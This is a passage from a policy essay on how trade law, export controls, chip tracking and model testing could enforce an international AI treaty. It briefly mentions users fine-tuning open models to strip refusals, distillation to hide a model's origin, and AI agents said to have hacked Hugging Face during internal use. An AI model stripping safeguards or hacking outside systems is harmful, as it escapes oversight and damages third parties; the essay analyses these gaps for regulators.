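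Diamonds were an easy case because the main producers and traders had already joined the scheme and few governments wanted to defend a trade that funded rebels. An AI waiver would be aimed at the United States, China or both. It would be realistic only if they were in the coalition, or if most other members were willing to break with the habit of deciding by consensus and outvote them.

### Source code and inspections

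Trade agreements can also limit what a regulator may demand from developers. Five agreements had provisions specifically on AI by 2024, according to da Fonseca Azevedo, and most of these provisions were promises to cooperate. Clauses on source code, the instructions that programmers write, could matter more because they create firm duties.

The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, bars governments from requiring access to source code as a condition of selling mass-market software from another member country. The rule doesn't cover software for critical infrastructure. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a broader clause that also protects algorithms, but it lets regulators and courts demand code for a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure.

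That exception would probably cover an inspector investigating an accident. It might not cover a rule requiring every developer to submit its code before every release, because a developer could argue that routine licensing is not a specific investigation. It is also unclear whether the clauses cover a model's parameters, which are produced by training rather than written as code. Regulators could reduce the risk by asking for test access and records of computing power first, and demanding code only if those were not enough. States that join an AI treaty could also agree that its inspection rules override these clauses among themselves.

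### Why a ruling might change little

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three judges to hear an appeal from a panel. It has had too few since December 2019, and now has none, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the ruling has no legal force while the appeal is pending.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. This was the 102nd attempt, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argues that the judges created rights and duties that members had never agreed to, and it lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Yet in February 2026 it appealed a ruling on its own tax credits to the Appellate Body, which has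 no judges. It did so at the same meeting where it blocked the appointments, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

Some WTO members have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It draws arbitrators at random from a pool of ten, and their decision binds both sides. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the MPIA covered 62 WTO members and 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and China take part, but the United States does not.

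So if China challenged Canada's ban, the two countries could get a binding result on appeal. If the United States challenged it and won before a panel, Canada could appeal to the empty court and keep the ban. The United States might instead respond with duties, without bringing a case, as it did with Brazil. In November Brazil asked for a panel over two American duties, of 25 and 12.5 per cent, that followed investigations under American law into Brazil's policies and alleged forced labour.

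Countries can also ignore rulings that are final. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) counted eight rulings on the agenda in October that governments had not carried out. The usual remedy is to let the winner raise trade barriers against the loser, which works badly when the winner is small. In 2007, Antigua and Barbuda won the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year over online gambling, but the United States never fully complied.

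Repairs to the WTO are unlikely soon. Its ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Spisak (2026), in *WTO Reform after Yaoundé*, called the conference a failure but thought smaller coalitions might make progress.

The reform talks that followed have four tracks: decision-making, foundational issues, development and a level playing field (WTO, 2026). Members discuss dispute settlement separately from these tracks, and one idea is to make panel reports final, which would remove the need for an appeal court. Trade β Blog's *WTO Reform* (2026) judged in October that the wider reform talks had produced many ideas but were unlikely to lead to agreement. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

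### What could the treaty's own judges do?

An AI treaty could create its own panel to hear disputes between members. The panel could include people who understand model testing, and the treaty could require it to decide within months. There is a precedent in aviation, where the ICAO Council can decide disputes about the Chicago Convention and states can appeal its decisions to the International Court of Justice.

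Such a panel would be most useful for reviewing decisions about certificates. Varenia could argue that the auditors had miscounted its chips or overlooked a law as effective as a licence, and the panel could order a new audit. This review would provide the due process that the shrimp ban lacked in 1998. The panel's written reasons would also help Canada if the case later reached the WTO.

Members could promise to use this panel before going to the WTO, but that might not prevent a WTO case. In a 2006 dispute over Mexican taxes on soft drinks, the Appellate Body held that a WTO panel could not decline a case it had the power to hear, even though Mexico wanted the wider dispute to go to a tribunal under the North American Free Trade Agreement. The treaty should also state that its trade rules prevail over WTO rules between members. The North American agreement gave similar priority to the Montreal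 Protocol and a few other environmental treaties.

Neither promise would bind countries outside the treaty, so they would keep all their WTO rights. The coalition could still let outsiders appeal when a certificate is refused. The United States might ignore the offer, but an appeal would give a smaller exporter such as Varenia a quicker way to regain its market than a WTO case.

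## Which AI activity would trade rules fail to reach?

Even if a country won every trade dispute over its AI rules, it could miss much of the activity it wanted to control, because trade restrictions work when something crosses a border and someone can stop it. A developer can send a model abroad as a file, serve foreign customers from its home country, or keep the model on its own servers.

### One model in three countries

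Suppose a Varenian company trains a model before Varenia earns its IAIO certificate, and posts the model's parameters online. A Canadian start-up downloads this open-weight model, fine-tunes it on medical records and builds it into software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It sells the software to hospitals in Germany. Canada and Germany both have certificates and ban AI from countries without them.

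| Step | Who has legal authority | What officials could see | What they could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in Varenia | Varenia | Varenia: the data centre and its records. Others: chip sales | Varenia: the training run. Others: further chip sales |
| Release online | Varenia and the hosting site's home country | The download page | The page, but not copies that people already have |
| Download and fine-tuning in Canada | Canada | Very little, unless the start-up reports it | The start-up's use of the model |
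| Sale in Germany | Germany and the EU | The software, its documents and the seller | The sale |

At two bytes per parameter, the model is a 140 GB file, which takes about 19 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. No customs officer sees the file, and Canada would probably have to rely on the start-up's own records. An expert with both files can usually tell that one model was made from the other, because fine-tuning leaves most parameters close to their original values. But the start-up could instead use the Varenian model's answers to train a different model, a method called distillation, and the two models would then have no parameters in common.

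### Whose law applies?

International law lets a country regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals and companies do abroad. Many countries also claim authority over foreign conduct that has serious effects at home. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this effects principle for competition law in *Intel* (2017), for conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. Germany could use the same reasoning to claim authority over the Varenian developer if the developer's model harmed German patients.

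Making a rule for someone abroad is much easier than enforcing it. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. German inspectors could not enter the Varenian data centre unless Varenia agreed. Germany could fine the developer but would struggle to collect if the developer had no assets in the EU.

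The EU AI Act avoids some of this difficulty by regulating access to the EU market. Under Article 2, it applies to anyone who puts an AI system or general-purpose model on that market, wherever they are based. It also applies to foreign providers and users of an AI system if people in the EU use the system's output. The Canadian start-up therefore couldn't escape the Act by running its software in Toronto and sending the hospitals only the rankings. Emergency triage is on the Act's high-risk list, so the start-up will have to meet the strict rules from December 2027.

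The Varenian developer would face lighter duties. Posting a model where people in the EU can download it may count as putting it on the market, but the Act exempts free, open-source models from most documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. If the developer had clearly excluded the EU from its release, the start-up would count as the model's provider under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Regulators could then reach the start-up, although it may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

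The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge its enforcement. EU data protection law has a similar reach and a longer record. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI a total of more than €90 million. The American company had built a facial recognition database from photos it found online. It has no office in the EU and denies that EU data protection law applies to it. France added a penalty of €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied with the original order.

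DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, told the Italian data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. In January 2025 the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and in the same week its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But anyone in Italy could still download the parameters of its R1 model.

### Open-weight models

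DeepSeek's R1 followed much the same path as the invented Varenian model. Microsoft and Amazon were offering it through their cloud services within two weeks of its release in January 2025. In February the American company Perplexity published an adapted version that answered questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. A ban on DeepSeek's own app would not have affected the cloud services or Perplexity's version.

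A coalition could forbid companies to host uncertified open models or sell products that run on them. This would work fairly well with hospitals, banks and large software firms, which are audited and have reputations to protect. It would do little to stop a criminal from using a private copy. Nobody can recall the copies if testers find a danger after release, and users can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals.

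Export controls have done little to address this problem. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a control on model parameters in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but it covered only certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private. BIS formally rescinded the control in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

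Regulators can download and test open models without the developer's permission. A coalition could therefore publish its own test results for an uncertified open model, which it could not easily do for a closed one.

### Renting computing power abroad

A developer that cannot import advanced chips can rent them in another country. It can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and download the finished model, so no chip crosses its own country's border. BIS (2026) gave this as the reason for a new rule that aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid export restrictions.

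The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and covers later changes of use, so a data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips may need a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

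"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an Nvidia H100 using 16-bit numbers, this gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, that many could train a model to the IAIO's licensing threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days. A Chinese company could therefore stay under the American limit and still train a model that the IAIO would want licensed. BIS adds together data centres that operate as a linked network, which makes it harder to get round the limit by splitting a large training run among them.

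Rented chips are in some ways easier to control than exported ones. A cloud company knows which account is using its machines and can cut off the customer at once, whereas a government cannot switch off a chip it has already let out of the country. But the cloud company may not know who is behind the account, since a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere. An AI treaty could require cloud companies to find out who owns their customers, much as FATF requires of banks.

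### Models that nobody sells

An import ban has no effect on a model that its developer uses only internally. Such a model might write code, design experiments or help to train its successor. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. During those months, OpenAI had a model that its customers could not use.

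Internal use can also harm outsiders. A check at the point of sale would have come too late to stop the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. The EU AI Act has a similar gap, because Article 2 generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

A system that certifies countries would help here if its standards covered training as well as sales, as the IAIO's proposed licence for frontier models does. But foreign governments would first have to learn that the model existed.

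Domestic law can supply some of that information. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. A treaty could require every member to adopt the same rules, although a government that wanted its companies to beat foreign competitors might not pass on what it learned.

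### Military and intelligence use

The EU AI Act, like the IAIO design, leaves out military AI. Governments could extend the rules to cover it, but trade penalties would still be a poor way to enforce them, because armed forces can buy from domestic companies and rarely need a foreign certificate.

The civilian and military industries also overlap. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell models to the public. A developer could submit its commercial model for testing and supply the armed forces with a modified version that no civilian regulator had examined. Trager and colleagues hope that governments will try out methods under civilian rules and later apply them to their militaries. That is plausible for secure ways of checking a model, but military systems would remain outside the regime for years.

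### Small models that catch up

Compute thresholds also miss small models that match older large ones. Google's PaLM, announced in 2022, had 540 billion parameters and learned from 780 billion tokens. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released in 2024, had 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion. Both scored about 69 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The usual formula puts their training compute at

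PaLM: 6 × (540 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Phi-3-mini: 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Phi-3-mini needed about a thirty-fourth of PaLM's training compute. PaLM would have needed an IAIO licence, but Phi-3-mini, which can run on a phone, would not.

Two models can get the same score on one test and still differ in ability, and a good exam score is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Phi-3-mini's training data also included text written by other models. Small models often depend on larger ones in this way, which gives regulators some warning. If testers find a dangerous ability in a large model, they can expect much smaller ones to have it within a few years.

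### Chips as the point of control

Chip production is highly concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory these chips need. Governments that control these companies could deny an uncertified country most of the world's advanced computing power, but not all of it, especially if the country were China. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that China's Huawei could make up to 200,000 advanced AI chips that year.

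American rules on chip sales to China have changed repeatedly. In January 2026, BIS published its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The United States now decides case by case whether to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress wants stricter rules, and by 8 December the House of Representatives had added three measures to the annual defence bill (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

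Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips or monitor their inventories. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. China had already condemned the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

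### How many chips get through?

Recent criminal cases involve large quantities of hardware, although the courts have yet to decide many of the allegations. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik News. In another case, prosecutors accused the owner of a California technology company of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

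In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in a chip-smuggling case involving 130 of the company's B300 servers (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)). At the usual eight chips per server, that is 1,040 chips, which could probably train a model to the IAIO's threshold in about a week.

The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says the diversion is indisputable but its exact volume is unknown.

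Resale makes controls hard to enforce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that leaks probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). Inspections can also fail. In an indictment announced on 8 December, prosecutors alleged that smugglers showed American inspectors replica servers after sending the real ones to China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

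### Locating and registering chips

A chip could help to prove where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known place. The time the answer takes sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds is no more than 200 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shanghai would take at least 37 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the secret key that identifies it.

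CSET compared the available methods and preferred this one, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It expects the system to produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price, but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's accuracy figure of about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A chip disconnected from the internet would not respond.

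The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its own tracking software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

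The bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including signals and "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), a critic with no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence. The allegations about replica servers support this objection. Surprise visits would help, as would checking the keys inside the chips instead of just counting servers.

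CSET also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. The registry that Trager and colleagues suggest could do this internationally. It would work best for new chips, since millions of chips are already in use and many of them cannot securely report their location.

### What can these checks show about safety?

To confirm that a model in use meets a safety standard, a regulator needs to know which training run produced it, how it performed in the required tests, and whether the developer has changed it since.

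| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Roughly where the hardware is | What the hardware is doing |
| Data-centre records | Who used the chips, when and how heavily | Whether the resulting model is safe |
| Tests of a model | How it behaved under those conditions | How it will behave in every other situation |
| Digital fingerprint of the parameters | Whether the file is the one that testers examined | Whether the tests were good enough |

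A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one of a model's parameters changes the code, so an inspector can check whether the model in a data centre is the version that passed testing. The inspector needs access to the servers, because a customer using the model online cannot calculate its hash. Fine-tuning a model also changes its hash, so the regulator must decide which changes require another test.

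The tests are the hardest part. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that rewording test questions can significantly change a model's results, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability or situation. The UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe. A regulator can therefore verify that a developer ran the agreed tests and met the agreed limits, but it should not present that as proof that the model is harmless.

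A test can also indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability without being able to show that it has one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions probably cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial of whether access to the model helps non-experts. These would give governments a better reason to stop a release, but would take longer than a set of automated questions.

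### Does the regime have to catch everything?

Failing to reach many small developers would matter less if most of the danger came from a few large ones that needed customers in member countries. There is some hope that large developers would comply, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models in 2025, even though its safety chapter is demanding.

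Meta refused to sign, despite its large European advertising business. Earlier that year, it had released its Llama 4 models under a licence that gave EU-based companies no right to use them directly. A developer can therefore withhold one model from a market while keeping its other business there. Market pressure is strongest when the developer earns money from the model itself, cannot replace the lost customers at home, and believes that members will enforce the ban.

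The standards would also have to cover every model a large developer trains. Otherwise the developer could sell a tested model abroad and keep a more dangerous one for its own use. The coalition would need the developer's government to cooperate, because foreign customers cannot see what happens inside the company.

Even then, controlling the largest developers would mostly delay the spread of dangerous abilities. At the rates of algorithmic progress cited by Epoch AI, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the leader's current abilities in 17 months to just under four years. A stolen or openly released model could shorten that to days. Governments could use the delay to fix vulnerable software or prepare vaccines, but the rules would not stop a small group from eventually getting the same abilities. Because one user could cause enormous harm with a biological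 weapon, members would also need safeguards outside AI, such as requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders.
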